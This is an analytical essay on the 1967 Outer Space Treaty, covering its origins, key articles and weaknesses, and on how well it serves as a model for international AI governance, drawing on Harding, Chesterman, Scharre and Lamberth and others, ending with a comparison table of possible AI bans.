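# The 1967 Outer Space Treaty as a model for international AI governance

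## What does the Outer Space Treaty require, and how was it agreed?

The Outer Space Treaty is the founding agreement of international space law. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened it for signature on 27 January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing, and it took effect on 10 October that year. In 17 short articles, it forbids states to claim territory in space or to station weapons of mass destruction there (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and others of comparable effect). It also makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space.

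The Outer Space Treaty had 115 parties in March 2024, according to the United Nations' *International Space Law Explained*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* lists Uzbekistan, Latvia and Malaysia as having joined since, which brings the total to 118. All the major spacefaring countries are parties.

The Outer Space Treaty is a principles treaty, a short text that sets general rules and leaves the details to later agreements. Four such agreements followed, on the rescue of astronauts (1968), liability for damage (1972), the registration of space objects (1975) and the Moon (1979). The United Nations (2002) describes each as developing particular concepts from the 1967 treaty.

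In recent years some writers, especially Verity Harding, have presented the treaty as a model for international rules on artificial intelligence. How well the comparison holds depends a good deal on what the treaty contains and why two hostile powers were willing to sign it.

### From Sputnik to signature

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the satellite mattered less than the rocket that launched it, which showed that the Soviet Union could send a nuclear warhead to another continent. In 1959, the UN set up a 24-member Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space.

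Meanwhile, both superpowers tested nuclear weapons in space. Howells (2024), in *What is the Outer Space Treaty?*, traces the treaty to fears of where this arms race would lead. The best-known test, the American Starfish Prime of July 1962, exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It disrupted electrical equipment in Hawaii, and the radiation it left behind damaged several satellites, including American and British ones. A year later the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in space.

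That autumn the UN General Assembly unanimously passed two resolutions. Resolution 1884, of 17 October 1963, called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on celestial bodies. Resolution 1962, of 13 December 1963, was a Declaration of Legal Principles for space. Neither was legally binding, but together they contained most of what later went into the treaty. *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, an overview by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), describes the treaty as largely based on the Declaration, with a few new provisions.

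Serious talks took about six months. On 16 June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. The UN committee's Legal Subcommittee worked through the text that summer, and the General Assembly adopted it on 19 December. The treaty needed only five ratifications to enter into force, but these had to include the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom.

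The treaty was agreed quickly, it seems, mostly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much to give up. Nobody had a base on the Moon in 1966, or any territory there to defend. According to Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, only three states had put satellites into orbit when governments designed the early space treaties. Neither side could be sure of landing people on the Moon first, so a ban on territorial claims protected the right of whichever came second to go there too. Under the weapons ban, each side similarly gave up an option it had not yet used in return for the other's promise not to use it either. The ban on claims would probably have been harder to agree after a landing, because one side would then have had something to lose by it.

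The treaty was also mainly a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote the drafts that mattered. Barentine and Venkatesan write that the process wholly shut out the voices of developing countries and Indigenous nations. That is a little too strong for the developing countries, since India, Brazil and Egypt had seats on the UN committee.

The drafters had no space law to build on, so they drew analogies with places that already had rules. The political scientist M. J. Peterson's 1997 study, *The Use of Analogies in Developing Outer Space Law*, focuses on the comparisons with airspace, the high seas and Antarctica. Each implied a different legal result. A state is sovereign over the airspace above its land. Applied to space, that rule would have made almost every satellite flight a trespass, because an object in low orbit passes over dozens of countries a day. No government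 had protested when Sputnik did so, and the treaty did not adopt the rule. On the high seas, no state is sovereign, all may pass, and each ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Articles I, II and VIII of the treaty are close to this, with a register of space objects in place of the flag.

The Outer Space Treaty's rules for the Moon draw on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned military bases and weapons tests on the continent and opened its stations to inspection. The space treaty repeats all of these provisions in some form, but it goes further on territorial claims. Seven states already claimed parts of Antarctica, so the 1959 treaty only froze their claims. No state had claimed territory in space, so the drafters could rule out claims altogether. They borrowed from earlier analogies where the provisions suited both the physical facts and what the United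 States and the Soviet Union wanted.

### What the main articles require

Article I makes the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind", which states must pursue for the benefit of all countries, rich or poor. It also gives every state the freedom to explore and use space, to do research there and to reach any area of a celestial body. These freedoms are fairly concrete, but the benefit clause sets no share for other countries, creates no fund and provides no test of whether a mission benefits anyone else. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to strengthen the clause by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. Only a handful of states ratified that agreement, and Sandler notes that none of them was a spacefaring power.

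Article II, the rule of non-appropriation, bars states from making any part of outer space their own, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Planting a flag on the Moon, for example, gives a state no title to the ground. The article does not define where outer space begins, and that question was still on the agenda in April 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Governments also disagree about whether the article lets companies own the minerals they extract.

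A recent dispute partly illustrates how Article II works in practice. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit belongs to Colombia. Satellites in this orbit, high above the equator, stay over one spot on Earth, which makes it valuable for communications. Eight equatorial countries had made a similar claim in 1976 and won little support. Ten governments objected to Colombia's declaration in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States and Russia objected within five weeks of each other, and both said the declaration conflicted with Article II. No court or council exists to rule on the matter, and Colombia remains a party with its declaration on file.

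Article IV contains the arms-control rules, which are much stricter for the Moon than for orbit. States undertake not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but the article does not mention any other kind of weapon there. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it allows only "peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of weapons of any type, though soldiers may take part in research. The treaty does not define "peaceful", which some read as non-military and others as merely non-aggressive. Sandler points out that the text also does not say what counts as a weapon of mass destruction, or whether a missile may pass through space on its way to a target.

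Article VI makes a state responsible under international law for all its "national activities" in space, so the state answers for a breach whether an agency or a private body carried out the activity. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", which in practice means a national licensing law. Malaysia, for instance, brought its Space Board Act fully into force in January 2025 and ratified the treaty that October. The treaty does not specify how close the supervision must be, or which state is the appropriate one when a company is based in one country and launches from another.

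Article VII covers liability, the duty to pay for damage, which can arise even when nobody has broken a rule. Liability falls on the state that launches an object, a state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility the launch uses, so several states can be liable for one satellite. The article does not specify what harm counts or how to value it. The 1972 Liability Convention filled part of this gap by imposing strict liability for damage on the ground or to aircraft. For collisions in orbit it requires proof of fault, which Sandler considers close to impossible without an agreed standard of care.

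Both articles are hard to apply to sales of satellites already in orbit, because the buyer's state may have had no part in the launch. The United Kingdom told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that such sales raise questions about registration, liability and supervision. It had just completed one transfer with Germany and had settled responsibility for the process in a separate agreement with Luxembourg.

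Articles X and XII concern openness. Under Article X, a state must consider, on an equal basis, requests from other parties to observe the flight of its space objects. It need not grant them, and the states concerned agree on the terms of any observation. Article XII goes further by opening all stations, installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. The treaty does not define what reciprocity requires of a state that has no station of its own. A larger gap is that Article XII gives no right to inspect a satellite in orbit or a rocket on its launch pad, where a breach of the orbital weapons ban would have to be found.

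### A treaty without institutions

The treaty sets up no agency, tribunal, enforcement procedure or regular meeting of the parties to support these rules. Three governments keep the ratification documents, and the UN Secretary-General passes on the information that states submit about their activities. Under Article XI, states have to provide this information only as far as is "feasible and practicable". Under Article IX, a state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with others' peaceful activities must consult before it goes ahead, but it does not have to change the plans afterwards. Any party may leave on a year's notice. An amendment needs acceptance by a majority of the parties and binds only those that accept it.

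The UN space committee, which meets every year, fills some of the gap, but it is not a meeting of the treaty's parties. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy group, found that 86 states were both members of the committee and parties to the treaty, while 18 members were not parties and 30 parties were not members. The committee's resolutions are recommendations. In 2019 it agreed on guidelines for keeping space usable over the long term, and officials at several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh costs against benefits when deciding how far to follow them.

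Sandler attributes the treaty's lack of institutions partly to timing. Treaties with a standing conference of the parties, in which the signatories meet regularly to review the text, began with the wetlands convention of 1971 and the endangered species convention of 1973. If the space treaty had come ten years later, it might have had one too. Sandler proposes adding one now. The conference would adopt agreed interpretations of the existing words, such as "continuing supervision", without amending the treaty, so national parliaments would have nothing new to ratify. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement of this kind among the parties counts in interpreting the text. Sandler would start with subjects on which states already largely agree, such as space traffic and debris, and leave weapons and mining for later.

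The legal route looks sound, but the politics are less promising. Sandler writes of a consensus that space needs new governance, but in April 2026 the United States told the Legal Subcommittee that the current framework is effective and that it wants no further binding agreements. Germany called the treaties "everything but outdated". Russia also praised them, but saw regulatory gaps and asked for a new instrument on registering space objects. A conference meant to produce binding interpretations would need at least the United States to change its position.

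Barentine and Venkatesan are gloomier. They think the space institutions that developed during the Cold War no longer work, and that the treaty, with no real means of enforcement or of settling disputes, depends on goodwill that is running out. They compare it to the League of Nations but still call it "our best option to date". Both are astronomers who say they are not scholars of war or international relations, and they offer more evidence of pressures on the treaty than of breaches. For instance, they raise the possibility that major powers already have nuclear weapons in orbit, but describe it as "speculative at best". The objections to Colombia's claim are some evidence against their view, since the United States and Russia were still defending Article II in similar terms in 2025.

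A conference could help if the problem is vague wording, but a lack of trust would hamper the conference too. Sandler accepts that any agreement reached there would depend on political will. The signs of political will are mixed. The Secure World Foundation reports that by July 2026 many states supported a UN summit in Vienna for the treaty's sixtieth anniversary in 2027, and Austria had offered much of the money, but the committee had not reached consensus on holding it.

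## Who has proposed the treaty as a model for AI, and what do critics answer?

The comparison between the Outer Space Treaty and AI comes mostly from Verity Harding, who directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge. She advised Britain's deputy prime minister and later spent more than a decade at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, where she was the first global head of policy. *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020), an essay for Cambridge's Bennett Institute, presented the treaty as an inspiration for people trying to govern AI. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) develops the case in a chapter on the space race, and also covers the histories of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the early internet.

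### Harding's argument

Harding wrote the essay to answer people in AI who doubted that governments could reach any global agreement on it, even on general principles. She points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in the middle of the Cold War, a time she describes as "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world". If they could agree then, tension between the United States and China need not rule out an agreement on AI now. She also sees similarities between space technology and AI. In both cases, nobody knew when or how the major advance would come, and people worried about all that could go wrong.

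One success is enough to refute the claim that rivals can never agree, but it does not show that agreement is likely, because other Cold War attempts failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one explanation reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. In 1967 neither side had a secure lead in the race to the Moon to protect. That difference may well explain the two outcomes better than the danger of the times does, and it is not encouraging for AI, where the United States has a lead that it wants to keep.

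Harding also calls the treaty's limited nature "a feature and not a flaw". Because governments settled for general rules, they had a framework in place before anyone landed on the Moon. If they had waited until they could predict every problem, they would have had none. In her reading, the treaty's central idea was that space belongs to the whole world and not to any one country or company.

She concedes that she does not expect the treaty to last as a framework for the future and does not think it can help with space debris or the military plans of the United States and Britain. In her view, its main fault is that the drafters did not foresee how cheap the technology would become, or that anyone other than a state could ever afford to explore space. She writes that the treaty does not account for companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin. This is slightly overstated, since Article VI requires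 states to authorise and supervise private activities in space. The drafters evidently expected some private activity, though hardly on today's scale.

The essay's other main lesson is about political leadership. Harding credits President Kennedy's aim of putting a man on the Moon "before this decade is out" with pushing governments to make policy for a technology that barely existed. She finds the same pattern in the British government's appointment of the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into embryo research, and in the Clinton administration's handling of internet domain names. The evidence for this lesson is weaker. Kennedy's aim was to win a race, and the treaty came about largely because its rules suited both sides. Harding partly allows for this when she urges policymakers to study governments' motives and use them to encourage cooperation. She also complains that talk of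 an American-Chinese arms race neglects Europe, Japan and Africa, but the treaty gives this complaint little support because it was mainly a deal between two superpowers.

In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a summary of the book, Harding explains that she cares about the politics of the space race more than technical details such as which side had the better satellites. In a 2023 interview with ai@cam, the university's AI programme, a member of her project praised the space treaty and thought a UN treaty on AI unlikely, but said that countries could still come together to refuse the worst abuses. The researcher gave the example of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

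A review in the Morning Star, a British left-wing newspaper, says the book uses the treaty in the same way. The reviewer objects that only two powers could reach space in the 1960s, and that both were relatively stable. France had also launched a satellite before the treaty was signed, but two governments could still settle most of the text between them. Two countries also dominate frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), which slightly strengthens Harding's argument. However, companies build these models, and neither government can speak for its AI industry as easily as the two space powers could speak for their space programs.

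### Firm rules and early timing

In 2020, Quartz, a business news site, discussed Harding's essay and compared the treaty's wording with the AI rules proposed at the time. In 2018, Canada and France had tried to set up a regulatory body for AI with the backing of the G7 group of rich democracies, but the United States blocked it, arguing that it would hold back American innovation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20, the European Union and the World Economic Forum adopted principles instead. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told Quartz that these "don't really have teeth". To show how vague they were, Quartz contrasted the OECD's line that "AI should benefit people and the planet" with the treaty's outright ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies.

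This comparison is a bit selective. Article I of the treaty, which requires space activities to benefit all countries, is about as vague as the OECD's sentence. The ban on lunar bases is much firmer, but no country had to give up a base to accept it. Now that countries have real plans for the Moon, some lawyers find that the treaty settles little. The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026) reports a talk by Michelle Hanlon, who directs a centre for air and space law at the University of Mississippi. She argued that the treaty is too vague to resolve disputes over lunar territory or orbital debris, and called for clearer rules.

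Zia Khan, who headed the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology and innovation, told Quartz that AI differs from the rockets of the 1960s because it is already in wide use. Businesses were increasingly relying on algorithms to automate their operations. He feared a repeat of climate change, where people had not thought hard enough about how they used oil and energy. If he is right, Harding's point about timing is much weaker, since the treaty's bans were easy to accept largely because they came early. Banning something that companies already sell takes it away from the people who make or use it. Her argument still works for systems that nobody has built or uses that nobody has adopted, where governments are in a similar position to the one they were in in 1966.

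Khan also said that any fixed rules governments wrote would probably be wrong or go out of date, and that there would be "no way to tweak them". He wanted a first attempt at international law along with a body that had the power to adjust the rules. The history of Antarctica supports him. An article in The Space Review, an online magazine, argues that the Antarctic and space treaties developed in the same way at first, then diverged over whether they were updated in time. The Antarctic countries hold regular consultative meetings and have added a protocol on the environment. Harding could accept Khan's advice without giving up her argument, since she describes the space treaty as "a foundation on which to build". But countries largely stopped building on it after the Moon Agreement of 1979, and nothing in the treaty obliged them to continue.

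### Chesterman's criticism

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, gives a more detailed criticism in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on Harding's book and two others. He says she exaggerates when she describes AI as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space once was, and adds that neither field was ever truly blank.

He is right about both. The drafters of the space treaty had a nuclear test ban, two UN resolutions and the law of the sea to work from. Maas and Villalobos (2023) note in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, that many international lawyers think existing law covers AI, including human rights law, the laws of war and the rules on state responsibility. This correction does not undermine Harding's argument, which requires only that governments can still add useful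 rules early, as the space drafters did with plenty of law already in place.

Chesterman's point about private interests is harder to answer. He finds space a curious example for a book that wants the public to have more say over technology, because private interests now drive space exploration. Elon Musk dominates the American space programme and is also a leading figure in AI. Harding had already conceded in 2020 that the treaty did not foresee private space companies, but that does not answer the objection. The two main signatories of 1967 ran their own space programmes, so they could keep most of their promises by controlling their own agencies. With AI, most of the expertise is in companies. Chesterman cites Stanford figures for 2022, when industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked.

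The treaty is also weak evidence for public participation, the book's main theme, because diplomats negotiated it. Chesterman notes that Harding's histories give much of the credit to a few exceptional leaders, among them Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. If the treaty depended on such leaders, it is a less reassuring precedent at a time without them. Harding herself writes that there is "neither the political will nor capacity" to lead on AI for the world's benefit. Chesterman thinks President Trump's second term has made matters worse. He also describes how the AI safety summits that began in Britain in 2023 had turned by February 2025 into an "AI Action Summit" in Paris that at times resembled a trade fair. Harding would presumably reply that her book calls for leadership rather than predicting it. That is fair, but then the success of 1967 cannot count as evidence that the leadership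 will come.

Chesterman suggests that the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example of control, since these weapons have largely remained unused and in the hands of states. He has a stake in this comparison because he has proposed an international AI agency that draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. He acknowledges that nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined techniques, while AI is a loose term for many things that are hard to contain. He also notes that AI has not produced anything like Hiroshima to show governments what it could do. His alternative overlaps with Harding's example, because Article IV of the space treaty also limits weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties differ from it mainly in having standing inspectorates.

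### The treaty among other analogies

Researchers who study AI governance have given the space treaty little attention. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. They mention Harding's case in one sentence, under political consensus-building and norm-setting, and cite the treaty as one that quickly settled what states expected of one another. The treaty is an odd fit there because it is binding and has no forum of its own, while most of the other examples are forums such as the G20 or non-binding guidelines.

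Maas and Villalobos note two concerns that bear on Harding's argument. Institutions that seek consensus among very many states may be slow, and they may end up with a "lowest-common-denominator" agreement. The space treaty avoided the first problem because two powers did most of the drafting and other states joined afterwards. It did not entirely avoid the second, since the treaty is short because the parties left out whatever they could not agree on. A small group drafting an AI treaty would presumably have to include China, and Maas and Villalobos report a counter-argument that leaving China out could produce a fractured and ineffective regime.

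They also warn against analogies with organisations that states set up decades ago. Governments now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. Part of this warning does not apply to Harding's model, because the space treaty created no organisation. But the treaty is binding, so the shift towards non-binding agreements still counts against it as a model.

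The choice of comparison can influence policy. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, describes how the American military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. This expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of a Cyber Command. He also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, although a majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

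Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including nuclear weapons but not outer space. The closest entry to space is "frontier", which suggests danger and opportunity, and perhaps a "wild, unregulated space". Harding's phrase about a new frontier and a blank sheet suggests the same and can lead readers to overlook the law that already applies. Maas mentions the space treaty once, as a warning about definitions. Its drafters did not anticipate a later Soviet system that could put nuclear weapons in space without technically placing them in orbit.

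Nuclear comparisons have a much larger literature. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She was looking for nuclear comparisons, so the number does not show how common they are relative to other analogies. The review's one passage on the space race concerns national prestige, not the treaty. Her main finding is still useful to Harding. She argues that an analogy can be valuable even when the two technologies differ a lot, because it can supply concepts, show what to avoid, or make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing.

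Harding mostly uses the space treaty for the last of these purposes, to persuade people that rivals can cooperate. Objections that rockets differ from software do little to weaken that argument. They matter more when she recommends particular features of the treaty, such as a short text agreed early, because those features may have worked only in the conditions of the 1960s.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, pays much more attention to such conditions. He compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not space. In his view, a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. The internet's looser arrangements may suit AI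 that poses little risk, and the rules for genetic engineering may suit AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain. Spaceflight in the 1960s would have come close to the nuclear case, since rockets were expensive and hard to hide. By this reasoning, Harding is wrong to set the technical details aside, because they affect which promises governments can check and therefore which ones they will make.

People who draft treaties on AI have mostly looked to nuclear and chemical agreements. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a proposed moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes their draft and two others, one from the campaign group PauseAI and one from Tolga Bilge. All three would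 create a new international body, and the review cites the IAEA as a relevant example. The space treaty has no such body, which probably helps explain why few drafters seem to have used it as a model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) includes the full text of an example agreement, with detailed commentary. It proposes that states hold off from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that verification could expose sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. It argues that the danger of a race justifies these sacrifices, but they are much greater than those either superpower made in 1967.

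## Could its ban on weapons in orbit be copied for AI?

Article IV of the treaty restricts where states may put weapons of mass destruction, but does not ban owning them. A state can, without breaking the treaty, build nuclear warheads and rockets powerful enough to lift them into orbit. Long-range missiles spend much of their flight in space, but only pass through it. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (2024) confirms that states may launch them under the treaty, even with nuclear warheads.

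The ban doesn't cover military satellites that spy, relay orders or guide weapons, and Project Ploughshares' *Arms control in outer space* finds no comprehensive prohibition on using conventional weapons in space, from space or against objects there. The treaty's frequent mentions of peaceful purposes probably don't rule out every kind of weapon in space, though the Arms Control Association reports that some analysts think they could. The peaceful-purposes rule in Article IV covers only celestial bodies, and the separate ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit would have no purpose if the treaty already kept all weapons out.

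A ban tied to a place is easy to state, because a warhead is either in orbit or not. AI software has no comparable location. The nearest equivalent would be a ban on giving AI a particular job, such as deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### Why some weapons bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, ask why some attempts to restrict weapons worked, comparing cases from antiquity to the war in Ukraine. Scharre was then director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank where Lamberth had been a fellow. They conclude that a restriction's success depends on how desirable and feasible it is.

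A weapon's desirability is its military value weighed against how horrible it is thought to be, which includes the suffering it causes, the harm to civilians and the risk of setting off a war. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but states that have them keep them because no other weapon can replace them. Gas is also useful, since it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most states have given it up because they judged that the suffering and the risk of being gassed in return outweighed the advantage.

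A ban's feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check on each other, and how many have to join. The clearest rules, such as "no gas", are simple enough that rivals can agree on them and see when someone breaks them. Rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances have done worse. Maritime law once required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships, and Germany stopped complying.

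Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on taking weapons into new domains, such as the Moon or Antarctica, succeeded "only when a clear focal point existed" and the weapons had little military value there. For example, in the negotiations for the 1971 Seabed Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted to demilitarise the ocean floor completely. The United States refused because it relied on sensors there to detect submarines. The two settled for a ban on weapons of mass destruction, which neither needed on the seabed.

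Article IV does well on most of these criteria. It had a clear focal point, the weapons offered little advantage in orbit, and only two governments had to agree at first. On verification, however, Scharre and Lamberth overstate the treaty's requirements. They write, and repeat in a 2023 article, that it requires states to let others view launches, but Article X obliges a state only to consider requests to do so. The treaty does give states a right to visit installations on the Moon, but nobody has built any there.

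The orbital ban has lasted for decades without giving governments any right to inspect satellites. They can track objects in orbit themselves, but tracking does not reveal what a satellite carries. The ban has probably lasted mainly because governments saw little value in the weapons. A ban on AI systems that governments badly want would be harder to sustain and would need much stronger checks.

### How the ban has fared

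The Soviet Union tested a way around the ban two days before signing it. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, records a successful test in January 1967 of the fractional orbital bombardment system. The system was designed to send a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down on its target before it completed one circuit of the Earth, so Moscow could argue that it had never placed a weapon "in orbit". The drafters apparently knew of the system and accepted a text that left room for it, since the same history describes it as the weapon that first pushed the superpowers towards a ban. Maas, however, thinks the drafters did not anticipate it. The superpowers agreed to give up such systems only in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally took effect.

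Anti-satellite weapons have developed largely outside the treaty. Koplow (2021), in *Apes on a Treadmill in Space*, counts 61 tests of them by the United States, Russia and China, compared with 1,790 nuclear tests by the same three countries. Most of the anti-satellite tests took place decades ago, and nobody has used such a weapon in war. Article IV does little to explain this restraint, because it does not cover conventional anti-satellite weapons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the Cold War restraint to a tacit understanding between the superpowers. It weakened in 2007, when China shot down one of its own satellites.

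Attempts to extend the ban have failed, partly over definitions. *Arms Control in Outer Space* (Ford, 2020) describes American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, which faltered when the Soviets insisted on including the American space shuttle. Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state when he wrote it, argues that nobody can define a "space weapon" properly, because any satellite that can manoeuvre can also ram another. He gives the example of a satellite that Russia called an inspector. In 2017 it released a smaller satellite, which launched an object at about 250 kilometres per hour.

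Ford was defending his government's rejection of a treaty drafted by Russia and China, so he had reason to stress the difficulties. Koplow thinks arms control could work better in space than it did for nuclear weapons, and suggests test bans among other measures. A test ban avoids much of the problem of defining a weapon, because it prohibits an act that other countries can observe. In 2022 the United States unilaterally promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. AI has the same dual-use problem as satellites, and rules about conduct may be easier to write than rules about what a system could do.

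The most direct challenge to Article IV came in 2024, when the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. Russia denied it. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban, arguing that the text should cover weapons of every kind. The General Assembly reaffirmed the treaty later that year (Kuramitsu, 2024, *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*), but its resolutions do not bind states. Developing such a weapon would not breach Article IV, which applies only once a state puts the weapon in space.

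If the accusation is right, the military value of a nuclear weapon in orbit has risen since 1967. There were few satellites for the Starfish Prime test to damage in 1962, but thousands are now in orbit, and armed forces depend on them. States may find it much harder to keep a ban they accepted easily if the banned weapon has since become useful.

Since 2025 the United States has planned to put interceptors in orbit to shoot down missiles in flight, as part of a missile defence system called Golden Dome. Article IV allows this as long as the interceptors are not weapons of mass destruction. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited space-based interceptors, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

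### Did the treaty ban something nobody wanted?

Historians disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, Hal Brands sees it as part of a successful effort against the arms race that prepared the way for more ambitious agreements. Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space. Many scholars believe the superpowers would never have signed if they had possessed the technology to put weapons there.

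The military case for this view is fairly strong. A satellite follows a predictable path that an enemy can track, and conventional weapons can destroy it. Putting a warhead into orbit takes extra fuel, and so does bringing it down accurately. A submarine can hide, approach its target and fire from close range, so generals who had submarines lost little when they gave up bombs in orbit.

A similar argument took place in 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, a post by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other dangers, made the case for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In the comments, Aguirre called the treaties on space and biological weapons "almost unreservedly good". One reader replied that legal experts he had interviewed thought the space treaty was a mess and did not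 expect it to last. The reader accepted that it had probably helped to demilitarise space, but was not sure that this had made the world safer, given how nuclear deterrence works. Another reader blamed later governments for failing to update the treaty. The first replied that laws predictably become outdated, so the people who make them should be held responsible when they do.

Some people did want weapons in orbit. *The Province of All Mankind* describes the American air force's strong ambitions to control space in the decade after Sputnik, and credits the treaty with ending "space control" as a political idea. The treaty probably strengthened a decision that already made sense because of cost and physics. Blinding lasers are better evidence that a ban can stop a usable weapon, since manufacturers had developed them and offered them for sale before states banned them in 1995. But armies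 kept a substitute, because the ban allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

### Why AI is harder to ban and to check

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is infeasible. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and armies use it for maintenance schedules and image processing as well as for weapons. People also disagree about what counts as AI, so a ban on it would be less clear than a ban on poison gas. They compare banning all military AI to nineteenth-century states promising to fight without any industrial technology. Those states did restrict some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, without restricting chemistry. Scharre and Lamberth think governments could likewise ban particular military uses of AI that seem especially dangerous.

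Even a narrow ban would need verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside, and the treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet give results that experts on all sides would accept as proof.

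*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) considers several ways round this problem. Inspectors could examine the software, but a state could change it as soon as they left. Governments could regulate visible behaviour, such as how unmanned ships act near other vessels, though a software update could change that too. They could also restrict physical features. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties likewise banned whole classes of missile, because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Finally, governments could control the specialised chips that AI needs.

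### Three possible bans

The table compares the orbital ban with three bans that governments might consider for AI.

*Author's own assessment, using the criteria of Scharre and Lamberth.*

| | Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | AI control of nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons without human control | Building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Low | Low for most states | High | Potentially enormous |
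| **Perceived horribleness** | Very high | Very high | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Clarity** | High | Fairly high | Low | Low without a technical threshold |
| **Ability to comply** | High | High | Doubtful in combat | Uncertain |
| **Verification** | Partial | Very weak | Weak | Possible while training needs many chips |
| **States needed** | Two at first | Nine | Many | Few at first, more later |
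| **Position in late 2026** | In force, under strain | National policies and political statements | No binding treaty | Draft texts, no treaty |

The closest AI equivalent to Article IV is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. "A human decides" is a good focal point, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Few leaders would want to hand over the decision, though a government might if it feared losing its leadership in a surprise attack and wanted an automatic response. Lamberth and Scharre point out that rivals could probably not verify a limit on AI in nuclear command, so each state would have to trust the others. That matters less than usual, because a state that cheated would mainly increase its own risk of an accidental war.

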